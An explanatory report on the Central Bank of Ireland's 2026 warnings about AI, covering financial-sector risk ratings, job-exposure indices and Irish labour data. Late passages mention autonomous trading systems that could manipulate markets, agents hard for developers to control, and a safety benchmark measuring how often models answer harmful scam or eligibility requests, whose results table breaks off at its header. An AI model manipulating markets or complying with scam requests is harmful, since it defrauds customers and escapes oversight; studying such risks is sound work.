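# The Central Bank of Ireland's 2026 warnings on AI, financial risk and jobs

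## The Central Bank of Ireland and the economy it watches

The Central Bank of Ireland (the Bank) is both the country's monetary authority and its financial regulator. In early 2026 it published two documents on artificial intelligence. In its *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook* (2026), dated 26 February, the Bank surveyed the risks facing the financial sector and judged that those from data, models and AI had risen. In *Digital Transformation*, published in March alongside the Bank's quarterly economic forecast, two staff researchers, Yadav and McIndoe-Calder (2026), estimated that at least 14 per cent of the workforce may hold jobs highly exposed to AI and digital automation, with little prospect that the technology will help workers rather than replace their work.

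The Outlook and the March article are separate documents with different subjects. The Outlook's foreword by the governor and its press release, *Central Bank sets out its regulatory and supervisory priorities* (2026), are both dated February. The Outlook is about banks, insurers, investment funds and the people who use them, while the March article is about workers in every part of the economy. The Central Bank of Ireland has a good deal of power over the first group but almost none over what happens to the workers.

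### What the Bank can and cannot do

Section 6A of the *Central Bank Act 1942*, the Bank's founding statute, sets out its objectives in the Law Reform Commission's up-to-date text. The Bank is part of the European System of Central Banks, which joins the European Central Bank (ECB) to the national central banks of the EU, and its primary objective in that role is price stability. Its other objectives include the stability of the financial system, the regulation of financial firms and markets with regard to consumers' interests, working payment systems, and the handling of credit institutions in difficulty. The list does not include employment or training, though one objective near the end is "analysis and comment to support national economic policy development".

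The Bank shares its power over price stability. Its governor, Gabriel Makhlouf, has a seat on the ECB's Governing Council, as the Central Bank of Ireland's *Strategic Role of the Central Bank* explains. The Council sets interest rates for the whole euro area, with a target of 2 per cent inflation over the medium term. If AI put a large number of people in Dublin out of work, the Bank could not cut rates for Ireland in response. It could only argue its case on the Council, where Ireland is one small economy among many.

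The Bank's power over financial firms is much more direct. In the Outlook, it put its remit at more than 3,300 firms and about 9,100 investment funds, which the Central Bank of Ireland's web page for the Outlook combines as "more than 12,000 entities". Roughly seven in ten of the 3,300 firms are retail intermediaries, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Annual Report 2025 & Annual Performance Statement 2025-2026*. These are mostly small brokers and advisers who sell other firms' insurance, loans and investments. At the end of 2025 there were also 48 credit institutions (including local branches of foreign banks), 211 insurers and reinsurers, and 171 credit unions. A supervisory statement about AI therefore has to make sense for both an international bank and a two-person brokerage.

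The Bank can inspect these firms, vet the people who run them and take enforcement action against them. It also has tools that work on the system as a whole, including limits on mortgage lending and the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must build up in ordinary times so that they can draw on it in bad ones. The Bank held the buffer at 1.5 per cent throughout 2025. None of these tools was designed for AI, but the Bank would use them if losses connected with AI began to threaten lenders.

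The Bank's role on behalf of workers is limited to analysis and comment. The government sets skills and training policy, with advice from bodies including the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder, who work for the Bank, call for retraining aimed at the most exposed occupations, but the Bank can neither order nor fund it. The Bank does have a link to the government, because the most senior civil servant in the Department of Finance (from here on, the Department) automatically has a seat on the Commission that governs the Bank.

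Central banks study jobs mostly because of their effect on wages. When workers are scarce, employers raise pay, and some of that increase feeds into prices. When unemployment rises, workers have less bargaining power and pay grows more slowly. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Role of the Central Bank within the Eurosystem* lists labour market issues as part of the analysis that staff prepare for the governor. The Bank's annual report also lists the effect of technological change on the labour market among the areas its economists worked on in 2025, so the March article was in line with the Bank's usual work.

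### How much weight each publication carries

The Bank's publications commit it to different degrees, and the Outlook commits it the most. The 2026 edition, the third, opens with a foreword signed by the governor and sets out what the Bank thinks and what its supervisors will do about it. The third of its five priorities is the Bank's response to technology-driven change, including AI. The Outlook gives firms advance notice of what inspectors will ask about, though it is not a regulation that a firm can break.

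The Financial Stability Review, published twice a year, is also an institutional document, but its question is narrower. It assesses risks to the financial system as a whole and the system's capacity to withstand them, whereas the Outlook also covers the treatment of consumers and investors, the soundness of individual firms and the integrity of the system. If an insurer's pricing model overcharged one group of customers, for example, that would be a matter for the Outlook even if the insurer were in no danger and no other firm used the model. A fall in AI companies' share prices that hit many funds at once would be a natural subject for the Review. The two documents overlap, since the Outlook also discusses stretched share prices.

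The Quarterly Bulletin contains the Bank's economic forecasts and commentary and is published in March, June, September and December, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Quarterly Bulletins* page. The forecasts and opening comment are the Bank's own, but the signed articles published alongside the Bulletin reflect their authors' views and not necessarily the Bank's, according to a disclaimer on its *Research Publications* page. The Bank describes these articles there as thematic analyses tied to its strategy and research agenda, and says that all its research goes through an editorial board or peer review.

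The March article falls under that disclaimer, so its 14 per cent estimate belongs to two named researchers, not the Central Bank. The estimate measures workers' exposure and does not forecast job losses. The statement "the Central Bank says 14 per cent of workers are at risk" is therefore strictly wrong on both points.

I would be too neat, though, to leave it there, because the Bank did not keep its distance from the article.

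The Central Bank of Ireland cited the article in the opening comment of its March 2026 *Quarterly Bulletin* to support the view that policy is likely to have a role in improving digital skills and helping some groups of workers change occupation. Robert Kelly, the Bank's director of economics and statistics, went further when introducing the Bulletin, telling the public that the Bank's own research had found one Irish worker in seven to be exposed to AI's growth. One in seven is about 14 per cent, but Kelly left out the "at least", the "may" and the condition that the jobs offer little potential for augmentation. That condition matters because many workers are exposed to AI in ways that could help them. The article is therefore the better source for the finding itself, though Kelly's remark is fairly good evidence that the Bank supports its general conclusion.

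Research technical papers are the most academic of the series. The Bank circulates them for comment before their authors submit them to journals, and the disclaimer covers them as well. In one of these papers, *New Technologies, Digital Skills, and Occupational Mobility*, Yadav, McHale and Galetti (2026) studied how gaps in skills, especially digital skills, keep Irish workers from moving between occupations. The March article contains a very similar finding, but Yadav is an author of both, so they are not two independent confirmations.

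### An economy that leans on foreign companies

Foreign multinationals play an outsized part in Ireland's small, open economy, which makes its headline statistics hard to interpret. According to the March Bulletin, gross domestic product grew by 12.3 per cent in 2025. That growth owed a lot to the polypeptide hormones used in weight-loss and diabetes drugs, which accounted for 95 per cent of the year's growth in goods exports. Modified domestic demand, a measure of spending inside the country that excludes some of the multinationals' more mobile investment, grew by 4.9 per cent. Employment, the most relevant of these measures for workers, grew by 2.2 per cent.

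Technology companies account for much of Ireland's services exports, as drug makers do for its goods exports. Information and communications technology (ICT) made up 62 per cent of services exports in 2025 and grew by 10.4 per cent, while other services exports shrank slightly. Much of this comes from foreign companies that serve other markets from Ireland. These companies have a far smaller share of employment. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder put ICT, finance and professional services together at 20 per cent of the workforce, and that includes Irish-owned firms, bank staff, accountants and solicitors.

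The public finances depend on the multinationals too. The Bank classed €16.5 billion of the corporation tax collected in 2025 as "excess", meaning more than it thinks the underlying economy can explain. Without that money, the government would have run a deficit instead of a surplus. This revenue comes from drug makers as well as technology companies.

The technology companies could leave Ireland more easily than the drug makers. A drug maker has sunk money into a plant it cannot move, while a company that sells software or advertising from a Dublin office has much less tied up there. The Bank made this point in the March Bulletin, calling the activity and employment of multinational services firms "footloose" and more vulnerable to shocks.

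In February 2026 the Department suggested, in remarks reported in The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers ‘most exposed’ to AI impact on jobs* (2026), that AI adoption might so far be concentrated in large multinational technology firms, with little spread to other sectors. It added that nobody knows how widely firms are using AI. In 2024, just over half of large enterprises in Ireland used AI, compared with 12 per cent of small ones. These figures are consistent with the Department's suggestion but don't prove it, because large firms are not necessarily foreign-owned and the figures are two years old in a fast-changing field. If the Department was right, the first effects on jobs would appear in a fairly small part of the workforce and could easily be hidden in a national average.

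### The labour market at the start of 2026

The Irish labour market was healthy by most standards when the two documents appeared. The March Bulletin put average employment in 2025 at 2.818 million and unemployment at 4.7 per cent of the labour force, or about 137,000 people. In 2013, when the country was still recovering from its banking crash, the unemployment rate was 13.8 per cent.

The labour market was still cooling. Employment grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, after 2.7 per cent the year before, and unemployment edged up from 4.3 per cent. Unemployment rose even though employment grew because the labour force, which includes people working and people looking for work, grew faster, by 2.6 per cent. In the last quarter of 2025, employment reached a record 2.83 million and unemployment was 4.4 per cent, down from 5.3 per cent in the summer. Most of that drop was seasonal, as young people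 went back to college and stopped looking for work.

Job growth was also uneven. Industry, construction and the sectors dominated by the state supplied most of the new jobs in 2025, while employment in consumer-facing sectors such as shops and hotels had been roughly flat for two years. All of the increase in vacancies over the year came from the public sector, so it did not suggest that employers in general were short of staff. Job postings on the recruitment site Indeed were 7.6 per cent lower in February 2026 than a year earlier.

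The Bank expected the slowdown to continue, with employment growing by 1.9 per cent in 2026 and 1.8 per cent in each of the following two years, and unemployment reaching 5.1 per cent by 2027. It attributed the rise in unemployment to weaker demand for labour as the domestic economy slowed, and to an unusually large group of young people about to start looking for work.

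## 2024 and 2025: the first estimates of how exposed Irish jobs are to AI

Employment figures show changes only after they have happened, and seldom show the cause. To identify earlier which jobs AI might change, economists estimate each occupation's *exposure*, meaning how far its tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do. The first official Irish estimate dates from 11 June 2024, when the Department and the Department of Enterprise published three papers under the title "Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?". The labour market paper found that 63 per cent of employment in Ireland was relatively exposed to AI. Officials were still quoting that figure two years later.

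The word "relatively" matters a good deal here, and the arithmetic behind the figure explains why.

### From AI applications to a score for each job

The Irish study took its exposure scores from the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) index, which the American researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans built in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). They started with ten applications in which AI had made measurable progress since 2010: playing strategy games such as chess, playing video games, recognising images, answering questions about images, creating images, understanding written text, modelling language, translating, turning speech into text and recognising instrumental music. They compared these with 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, deductive reasoning and finger dexterity. The abilities come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database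 that describes what each occupation requires.

Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform supplied the link between the two lists. Their survey answers gave every pairing of an application with an ability a relatedness score, x, between 0 and 1. Oral comprehension, for instance, scored 0.89 with translation but only 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up the ten scores for one ability gives that ability's exposure:

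$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

Here i stands for the application and j for the ability, so no ability can score more than 10.

The next step takes account of how much each occupation, k, relies on each ability. O*NET rates an ability's prevalence in the occupation (L) and its importance there (I). Felten and colleagues divided each rating by the maximum on its scale, so that the two count equally, and multiplied them to get a weight. The occupation's score is the weighted average of its abilities' exposure:

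$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

Without the division, an occupation that needed many abilities would score highly simply because it had more of them to add up. Surgeons, who need reasoning, good eyesight and steady hands, had the third-highest total, just ahead of physicists. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th out of roughly 800 occupations. The division is reasonable, but it lowered surgeons' rank without any change in what AI can do.

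Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries are at the top of the ranking, and dancers, roofers and bricklayers are near the bottom. Jobs that rely on cognitive abilities rank higher because all ten AI applications relate more to those abilities than to physical ones. Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would help workers such as actuaries or replace them.

### Adjusting for complementarity

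Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), most of them from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to fill that gap in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. They added a score for *complementarity*, which is how likely AI is to support workers in an occupation rather than replace them. They argued that this depends on social choices as well as technology. People may be reluctant to let AI fly a plane or diagnose a disease unsupervised, even if it can, because mistakes would be so serious.

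To put a number on this, the team went back to O*NET and picked 11 of its 57 "work contexts", which describe the conditions of a job. They sorted these into five components and added a sixth for education and training:

- communication: face-to-face contact and public speaking
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- physical conditions: work outdoors or close to other people
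- criticality: the consequences of errors, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions
- routine, with higher scores for less automated and less structured work
- skills: the education, training and experience the job requires

Each component has a score out of 100. The complementarity score, θ (theta), is their plain average divided by 100. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The adjusted index, C-AIOE, then discounts an occupation's exposure by its complementarity:

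$$\text{C-AIOE}_k = \text{AIOE}_k \times \bigl(1 - (\theta_k - \theta_{\min})\bigr)$$

Hand cutters and trimmers have the minimum θ, so they get no discount, while surgeons have the maximum and get the largest discount, 47 per cent. A higher C-AIOE means a greater risk of replacement.

The adjusted index only ranks occupations. To get the well-known split between jobs that AI may help and jobs that it may replace, Pizzinelli and colleagues compared exposure and complementarity separately with their medians, which sorts occupations into four groups. Occupations above both medians stand to gain most, while those with high exposure but low complementarity face the greatest risk. Complementarity matters less in the two low-exposure groups because AI has less to do with the work.

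The Irish study used the same method. Its cut-offs were 6.002 for exposure and 0.576 for complementarity, according to TASC's *Accounting for workers in the age of AI*, a think-tank report on financial services workers.

The example below applies those cut-offs to a clerk and a doctor. It uses three abilities instead of 52, and every score except the minimum θ of 0.31 is invented.

| Illustration with invented scores | Clerk | Doctor |
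|---|---|---|
| Weight on written comprehension (exposure 8) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weight on deductive reasoning (exposure 7) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight on finger dexterity (exposure 3) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Sum of weights | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| **AIOE** (total divided by weights) | **6.5** | **6.5** |
| Complementarity, θ | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **C-AIOE** | **5.9** | **4.0** |

The doctor uses more abilities, and more heavily, but the division cancels that out and both jobs score 6.5, above the exposure cut-off. Suppose the clerk's six complementarity components, in the order listed above, are 50, 35, 30, 45, 40 and 40, which average 40. The doctor's are 70, 75, 50, 70, 55 and 100, which average 70. The cut-off for θ is 0.576, so the clerk, at 0.40, is in the group at risk of substitution and the doctor, at 0.70, is in the group that AI is likely to help.

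The exposure score is no evidence that the doctor's work is harder for AI than the clerk's. The difference between them comes entirely from θ, which reflects a judgement that patients and hospitals will keep wanting a person in charge.

### What the 2024 study found

The Department of Finance's *Ministers McGrath and Burke publish ‘Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe’ reports* (2024) summarised the results and called the gap between Ireland's 63 per cent and the 60 per cent average for advanced economies marginal. The 60 per cent is the IMF's estimate, and IMF (2024) slides put the worldwide figure at about 40 per cent.

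The 63 per cent consists of 33 per cent in occupations where AI is likely to complement workers and 30 per cent in occupations where it could substitute for them. Both figures are shares of all employment, but Wilson (2024), in *The Future of Work*, a set of slides for a round table on AI and employment, mistakenly gave them as shares of the highly exposed jobs only. That would reduce the group at risk from 30 to about 19 per cent of workers.

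The Irish Times' *Women more exposed to jobs impact of AI, Government research finds* (2024) reported that doctors, lawyers and librarians are in the first group. Accountants, administrators and secretarial workers are in the second. TASC counted 102 "high gain" and 72 "at risk" occupations among the more than 400 in the study. Ireland's 30 per cent at risk is close to the 32 per cent for the United Kingdom and 29.7 per cent for the United States that Pizzinelli and colleagues found with the same method.

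The difference between the sexes made the headlines. In TASC's account of the study, 76 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men work in highly exposed occupations, and 38 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men work in occupations at risk of substitution. Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first leaves 38 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men in occupations that AI is likely to help, so women are more likely than men to be in either group. Most of the gap in risk arises because more men work in farming and construction, where exposure is low. Among exposed workers alone, the gap is much smaller, with half of the women and 45 per cent of the men at risk of substitution.

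Exposure is highest in finance and insurance, at 97 per cent of workers, and in information and communication, at 94 per cent. It is lowest in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Education is also above 90 per cent, but its complementarity is higher because teaching involves so much personal contact. The financial firms that the Bank supervises employ some of the most exposed workers in the country. Many of these firms are in Dublin, the region with the highest share of exposed workers, at 71 per cent.

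Exposure rises with education, to about 95 per cent of people with doctorates, and complementarity generally rises with it. Even so, 38 per cent of people with an honours bachelor's degree work in at-risk occupations, compared with 30 per cent of the workforce as a whole. In the journal version of the study, *Occupational exposures, complementarity and the potential consequences of A.I.*, Williamson, Coates and colleagues (2025) also found that younger workers in Ireland were more exposed than older ones.

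Exposure also rises with earnings. In its statement, the government took this as a sign that higher earners stand to benefit most. The IMF team's results for other countries support that reading. The team found that the jobs AI is likely to help were concentrated among high earners, while the jobs at risk were spread fairly evenly across the earnings scale.

### How to read the 63 per cent

The exposure cut-off is the median across a list of US occupations, so by definition half of the occupations on that list count as highly exposed. In Ireland, 63 per cent of workers hold jobs in the more exposed half, compared with about 50 per cent if workers were spread evenly across the list. If AI became twice as good at everything, every occupation's score and the median would double, and the figure would still be 63 per cent. The figure is useful for comparing countries or groups of workers, but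 it does not measure how much of Irish work AI can do.

When Pizzinelli and colleagues proposed the method, they warned that the underlying index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. It has still been used to produce headline figures. TASC, for example, wrote that about 30 per cent of Irish jobs "face a significant risk of displacement", although the method shows only that the risk is larger in those jobs than in other occupations, not how large it is.

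A median also splits the ranking where many occupations have almost the same score, so a job with a θ of 0.58 counts as one that AI will help, while one with 0.57 counts as at risk. The exposure cutoff is just as sensitive to small differences. Felten and colleagues placed surgeons at the 52nd percentile of exposure, but Pizzinelli and colleagues, starting from the same index, placed them in the low-exposure half.

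The scores are also old. In its statement, the government acknowledged that the ten applications are all "narrow" AI, and that the measure doesn't cover robots or recent uses such as summarising documents. Michael McGrath, then Minister for Finance, told reporters that the principles still applied, and that the risks and opportunities had if anything grown since the data were collected.

Pizzinelli and colleagues were less worried about this because, they argued, Felten's definition of AI already covers large language models, the technology behind tools like ChatGPT. Language modelling is one of the ten applications, though it counts for no more than playing video games or recognising instrumental music. Felten and colleagues also found that changing the set of applications barely changed the ranking, because all of them relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities. The order of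 occupations is therefore probably less outdated than the list of applications suggests.

The measure of complementarity may hold up less well over time. The IMF team selected its 11 work contexts by their own judgement and expected the concept to lose some of its force. As AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, it could take over work even in skilled jobs with a lot of responsibility. The team added that workers in highly complementary occupations could still lose out if they lacked the skills to use AI. The reassuring 33 per cent in the Irish result is therefore less secure than the 30 per cent, which could grow at its expense even if no worker changed job.

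### Other measures give other answers

Researchers have defined exposure very differently, and the definition affects which workers count as exposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues reviewed several alternatives. One measures the overlap between the wording of AI patents and the tasks in a job. Another counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes. Briggs and Kodnani, in a 2023 paper published by Goldman Sachs, went through work activities by hand and judged which were simple enough for AI to complete.

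When the IMF team compared these measures with Felten's index, most broadly agreed with it, including a later version by Felten's own group that covers only language models. The exception was the Goldman Sachs measure, which correlated negatively with Felten's index, so occupations that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. This result is tentative because the team didn't have the original data and had to reconstruct the measure from its published description.

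It still matters for Ireland because Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, took the total job losses in their main scenario from Briggs and Kodnani but used C-AIOE to distribute them across Irish occupations. If the IMF team's reconstruction is right, the total and its distribution rest on measures that disagree about who is exposed. Doorley and colleagues did rerun their scenario with a third index as a check.

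Estimates of total exposure also vary. In a presentation titled *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*, Department official Hrynczuk (2026) cited global estimates ranging from 18 to 40 per cent. The presentation still used the 2024 scores, this time as a starting point for studying actual changes in employment.

Occupational indices also give everyone with the same job title the same score. The Irish scores are based on O*NET, which describes American jobs, so they are accurate only if an accountant in Cork does much the same work as one in Chicago. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages*, a 2025 working paper, instead estimated the tasks that workers in each country do. It found that exposure was far lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, largely because people in the same occupation did different tasks. The error for Ireland is probably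 smaller, since Irish and American offices have more in common. But the paper also found that exposure in high-income countries had been rising because the tasks within occupations were changing, which fixed scores cannot capture.

Some newer work relies on evidence of how people use AI rather than judgements about what it could do. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks and the effect on wages*, separated "augmentative" exposure, where AI supplements a worker's tasks, from "automative" exposure, where it performs them. They discussed how the Pew Research Center and the AI company Anthropic sort tasks by whether AI commonly supplements or replaces the worker. The IMF team, by contrast, inferred complementarity from the conditions of the job. A secretary who uses AI every day to draft letters faster could therefore count as augmented under the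 usage-based approach but at risk under the IMF's.

*Follow the money*, a 2026 paper, measures exposure through AI start-ups, so its measure is closer to what companies are trying to sell than to what the technology could do in principle. It still does not show whether a particular employer has bought anything. *AI exposure and task detachability*, also from 2026, uses Felten's index but describes it as a measure of potential. The index does not show whether an employer has adopted AI or whether AI has helped or replaced anyone.

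The estimate of at least 14 per cent in the Bank's March 2026 article is also based on exposure and the prospect of augmentation. A different cut-off or index can produce a gap as large as the one between that figure and the 30 per cent, so the two figures do not show that the risk halved in two years.

### The Expert Group's more hopeful report

In November 2025 the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs published a much more optimistic report, *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market* (Smyth, 2025). It repeated the 63, 33 and 30 per cent figures without re-estimating them, and concluded that AI could benefit the Irish economy considerably by helping to close productivity gaps and ease labour shortages.

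The new evidence was about how quickly Ireland was taking up AI. The share of enterprises using it rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to just over 15 per cent in 2024, and the share of job advertisements mentioning AI had doubled since 2023. By Hrynczuk's figures, the share of advertisements reached 11 per cent in November 2025. Ireland also had a good supply of skills. In 2023, 73 per cent of people had at least basic digital skills, compared with 56 per cent across the EU, and LinkedIn ranked the country fifth in the world for AI talent.

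These figures are encouraging, but most of them concern workers whom employers want because of AI. The 2024 study's 30 per cent were accountants, secretaries and telephone salespeople, and more advertisements for machine-learning engineers do little to help them. Smyth noted that many of the AI positions seemed to require previous experience in software engineering or data work. The talent ranking is also a soft measure, because it depends partly on the skills that LinkedIn members add to their own profiles, and "ChatGPT" is among the most common. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a country can have a shortage of AI specialists and a surplus of clerks at the same time.

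The figures for businesses don't fit together well either. For 2024, Smyth cited both the 15 per cent of enterprises using AI and a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which 33 per cent of small and medium-sized Irish firms used generative AI. Nearly all enterprises are small or medium-sized, so the surveys must have counted different things, perhaps because one included staff who tried ChatGPT on their own initiative. The Department had good reason to say a few months later that nobody knew how widely firms were using AI.

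The OECD survey contained the report's only direct evidence on staffing. Most of the small and medium-sized Irish firms surveyed said generative AI had made little difference to how many people they needed. This is only partly reassuring, because the survey left out large employers, which use AI most, and dates from 2024, when many firms had only just started using it. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's press release, *Ireland’s AI job market doubles in two years, signalling strong economic momentum* (2025), led with the growth in AI jobs. Smyth was more guarded, and wrote that the effect on overall employment was "less clear cut".

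## The February 2026 Outlook: AI as a risk to the financial sector

Finance and insurance is the Irish sector most exposed to AI by the 2024 study's measure. In the Outlook, the Bank looked at many of the same firms, but considered how AI could affect their customers, investments and computer systems rather than their staff.

### How the Bank rates a risk

The Central Bank of Ireland sorted the main risks into ten areas under three themes: the world economy and geopolitics; how firms run themselves and respond to change; and long-term forces such as climate change. Each area has a colour for its severity, an arrow for the change since the previous year and another for the outlook over the next two years.

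| Risk area | Severity | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **World economy and geopolitics** | | |
| Operational risks and resilience | red | none |
| Asset valuation and market risks | amber/red | up |
| Liquidity and leverage | amber | none |
| Credit and counterparty | amber | none |
| **How firms operate and respond** | | |
| Consumer and investor detriment | amber | none |
| Financial crime | amber/red | none |
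| Risk management and risk transfer | amber | none |
| Data, modelling and AI | amber/red | up |
| **Long-term forces** | | |
| Climate and environment | amber | none |
| Business model and strategy | amber | none |

An appendix describes four levels of severity. A risk is "severe" if conditions are already very adverse or volatile and could do severe harm, or if there is a very high chance of this within about two years. It is "significant" if conditions are getting worse, if political or economic uncertainty makes the future very hard to judge, or if a swing in sentiment could quickly do damage. "Moderate" means conditions are roughly normal for the business, and "limited" means they are calm and stable. The Bank dropped inflation and interest rates from the list in 2026 because they had fallen to moderate, so amber presumably means significant and red means severe, with amber/red in between.

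The ratings are judgements supported by indicators, and they combine many kinds of firm. They do not include a probability or a sum of money, so amber/red does not mean the Bank expects losses of any particular size. Year-to-year changes are probably more informative than the colours. Only two of the ten areas got worse in 2026, and AI plays a part in both.

### Data, models and AI

The rating that includes AI also covers much older problems. Out-of-date customer records, for example, would count as a data risk even at a firm that had never used AI, so the rise in the rating does not measure AI risk alone.

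Leading financial firms have long used advanced models, but the Bank says many more firms now use AI tools from outside suppliers. A bank that builds its own credit model knows what data went into it and can examine how it works when something goes wrong. A firm that buys one may know much less, but it is still responsible for the results.

Models also learn from past data, so a model trained on how borrowers behaved during years of steady trade may make wrong predictions when tariffs or a war change that behaviour. If that happens, a firm that uses models for more of its decisions will get more of them wrong at the same time.

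AI can amplify a firm's existing weaknesses, and the Bank's inspections suggest that some of these come from its culture. Where the culture is poor, staff may not feel able to point out that a data set is inaccurate or that a model has serious limits. Errors then build up unnoticed, and better computer systems alone do not solve the problem. An AI system that relies on inaccurate data could repeat one error in thousands of decisions.

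The Bank's contacts with insurers, including a 2025 survey, showed that most already used AI or intended to start soon. The most popular kind was generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Insurers hoped, among other things, to set prices more accurately, but a model that is better at spotting expensive risks could raise premiums for the people who most need cover. The Bank warned that without proper controls, AI could discriminate, exclude vulnerable customers or produce decisions on prices and claims that nobody could explain to them.

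Trading firms have used AI for longer, for example to predict prices and watch for market abuse. The Bank found gaps in technical expertise at the Irish companies, which seemed to rely heavily on their parent groups to develop AI and set the controls on it. An Irish subsidiary could therefore be responsible for trades that only its colleagues abroad understand. Ireland has only eight authorised trading firms, but they include four of the most significant market makers in EU securities markets. Other investors depend on market makers because they stand ready to buy and sell. In the funds sector, the Bank was concerned that systems that trade with more autonomy and learn as they go could disrupt or even manipulate markets.

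For 2026, the Bank planned to map the use of AI in banks, question individual insurers about their AI strategies and inspect trading firms where AI materially affects trading or surveillance. It also promised to consider AI in all its thematic reviews of investment firms. Much of this work is fact-finding, which suggests that the Bank did not yet fully know how firms were using AI. It listed no AI work specific to retail intermediaries, credit unions, payment firms or non-bank lenders. The list is not exhaustive and most of these firms are small, but small firms such as brokers can also buy chatbots easily.

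### The price of AI shares

Asset valuation risk rose partly because share prices had come to depend on hopes for AI. Investors pay high prices for AI-related shares because they expect the many billions that companies are spending on AI to produce large profits. If they come to doubt how well AI will work or how quickly businesses will adopt it, they will pay less for the shares and for the debt that finances the spending. Prices can fall without any AI system malfunctioning, and long before anyone knows whether the profits will appear.

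The Central Bank of Ireland cited the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released models that performed about as well as the best available, after much less investment than its competitors had made. Markets became volatile as investors reconsidered the value of the incumbents' approach. AI's success could also lower some share prices, because investors may sell shares in companies whose industries stand to lose from it.

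Two features of the market could make a fall worse. AI-related shares are a large part of the US stock market, so a fund that tracks a broad US index holds many of them whether or not its manager believes in AI. Funds and other non-bank institutions also hold nearly half of the world's financial assets, and they increasingly use borrowed money. If their investors all want to withdraw at once, some funds may have to sell into a falling market and push prices down further.

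Ireland has an unusually large role in the investment fund industry. Funds authorised there held almost €5.3 trillion in September 2025, and the country hosts two-thirds of the euro area's assets in exchange-traded funds, many of which track an index. Many of their investors live abroad, so losses from a crash would spread well beyond Irish households. Spending on AI was also supporting economic growth, especially in the United States, so a loss of confidence in AI could hurt the wider economy as well as investors. The Bank did not predict when a correction might come.

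### Cyber-attacks and fraud

Operational risk, which includes cyber-attacks and system failures, is the only area rated red. In its press release for the Outlook, the Central Bank of Ireland attributed the high level of risk to geopolitical tension, advancing digitalisation and increasingly complex operating models. AI is therefore one of several causes, and its contribution to the rating is hard to separate from the others.

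AI makes attacks easier to carry out and more convincing. Criminals who lack technical skill or fluent English can now get help with both from generative AI tools, and can send far more messages. The Bank cited a figure from the EU's cybersecurity agency that AI reportedly supported more than 80 per cent of phishing worldwide in early 2025. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. The figure does not show how many of the messages worked, or whether phishing increased.

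Firms can also use AI to defend themselves. The Bank was concerned that cyberattacks may become faster and larger than traditional defences can handle while firms are still working out how to govern AI. Banks had reported more attacks that flood their websites with traffic, although the disruption so far had been brief.

Fraud comes under financial crime, a risk the Outlook rates amber/red and unchanged. Criminals use AI to deceive customers and get round banks' controls. Instant payments help them because the money may be gone before a victim realises that a message was fake.

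In 2024, payment and e-money firms resident in Ireland recorded €57 million in fraudulent payments, three times as much as the year before. The value of their transactions grew by 66 per cent, so fraud per euro moved rose by about 80 per cent. The Bank called AI-driven "social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people rather than computers, a primary threat to these firms. It did not estimate how much of the €57 million involved AI, so these figures do not show that AI caused the increase.

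### Agents, suppliers and customers

The Outlook has a chapter on AI, in which the Central Bank of Ireland paid particular attention to agentic AI. These systems plan and carry out several steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. A chatbot might tell a customer which savings account pays the most interest, while an agent could open the account and move the money.

Some financial firms were already using AI agents internally. Technology, payment and card companies had developed protocols that allow agents to make payments, and there was early evidence of agents in European finance, including in cryptocurrency transactions. The vast majority of transactions still went through traditional channels. The Bank was concerned about the complexity of agents. An agent may combine several language models with other tools, which makes its behaviour hard to understand and control, even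 for its developers.

Relying on a few suppliers is a separate problem. If one company's AI supports a bank's customer service, fraud checks and software, an outage could affect all three at once. A trade dispute between governments could do the same, and four US companies hold about 70 per cent of the EU's cloud computing market. The Bank told firms to consider what they would do if they lost access to these services.

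Financial firms already have legal duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The Act aims to make firms manage their technology suppliers and have credible plans for leaving them. The Bank found that most firms had drawn up the required frameworks but were still putting them into practice.

Firms can reduce their dependence on leading AI companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. But these models are easier to misuse, because their developers have little control over them once other people have copies.

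The Bank also considered what customers think of AI. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 46 per cent of Irish respondents were concerned about bias and discrimination and 50 per cent about data protection, while 78 per cent wanted more transparency about AI in products and services. Another survey found that 70 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 used AI, compared with 12 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Older people who don't use AI themselves may still have their health insurance priced with the help of an AI model.

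### A test of the models' safeguards

To see how well AI models resist misuse in finance, the Central Bank of Ireland turned to a published academic test called AIR-BENCH 2024. The researchers behind it gave models instructions that count as harmful under regulations and company policies, and recorded how often each model refused. A score near 1 means that the model refused almost every request, and a score near 0 means that it answered almost all of them. The Bank selected four categories related to finance and reported the scores of 22 models. A few of them, with the averages for all 22, show the pattern:

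| Model | Scams | Credit eligibility | Insurance eligibility | Other financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
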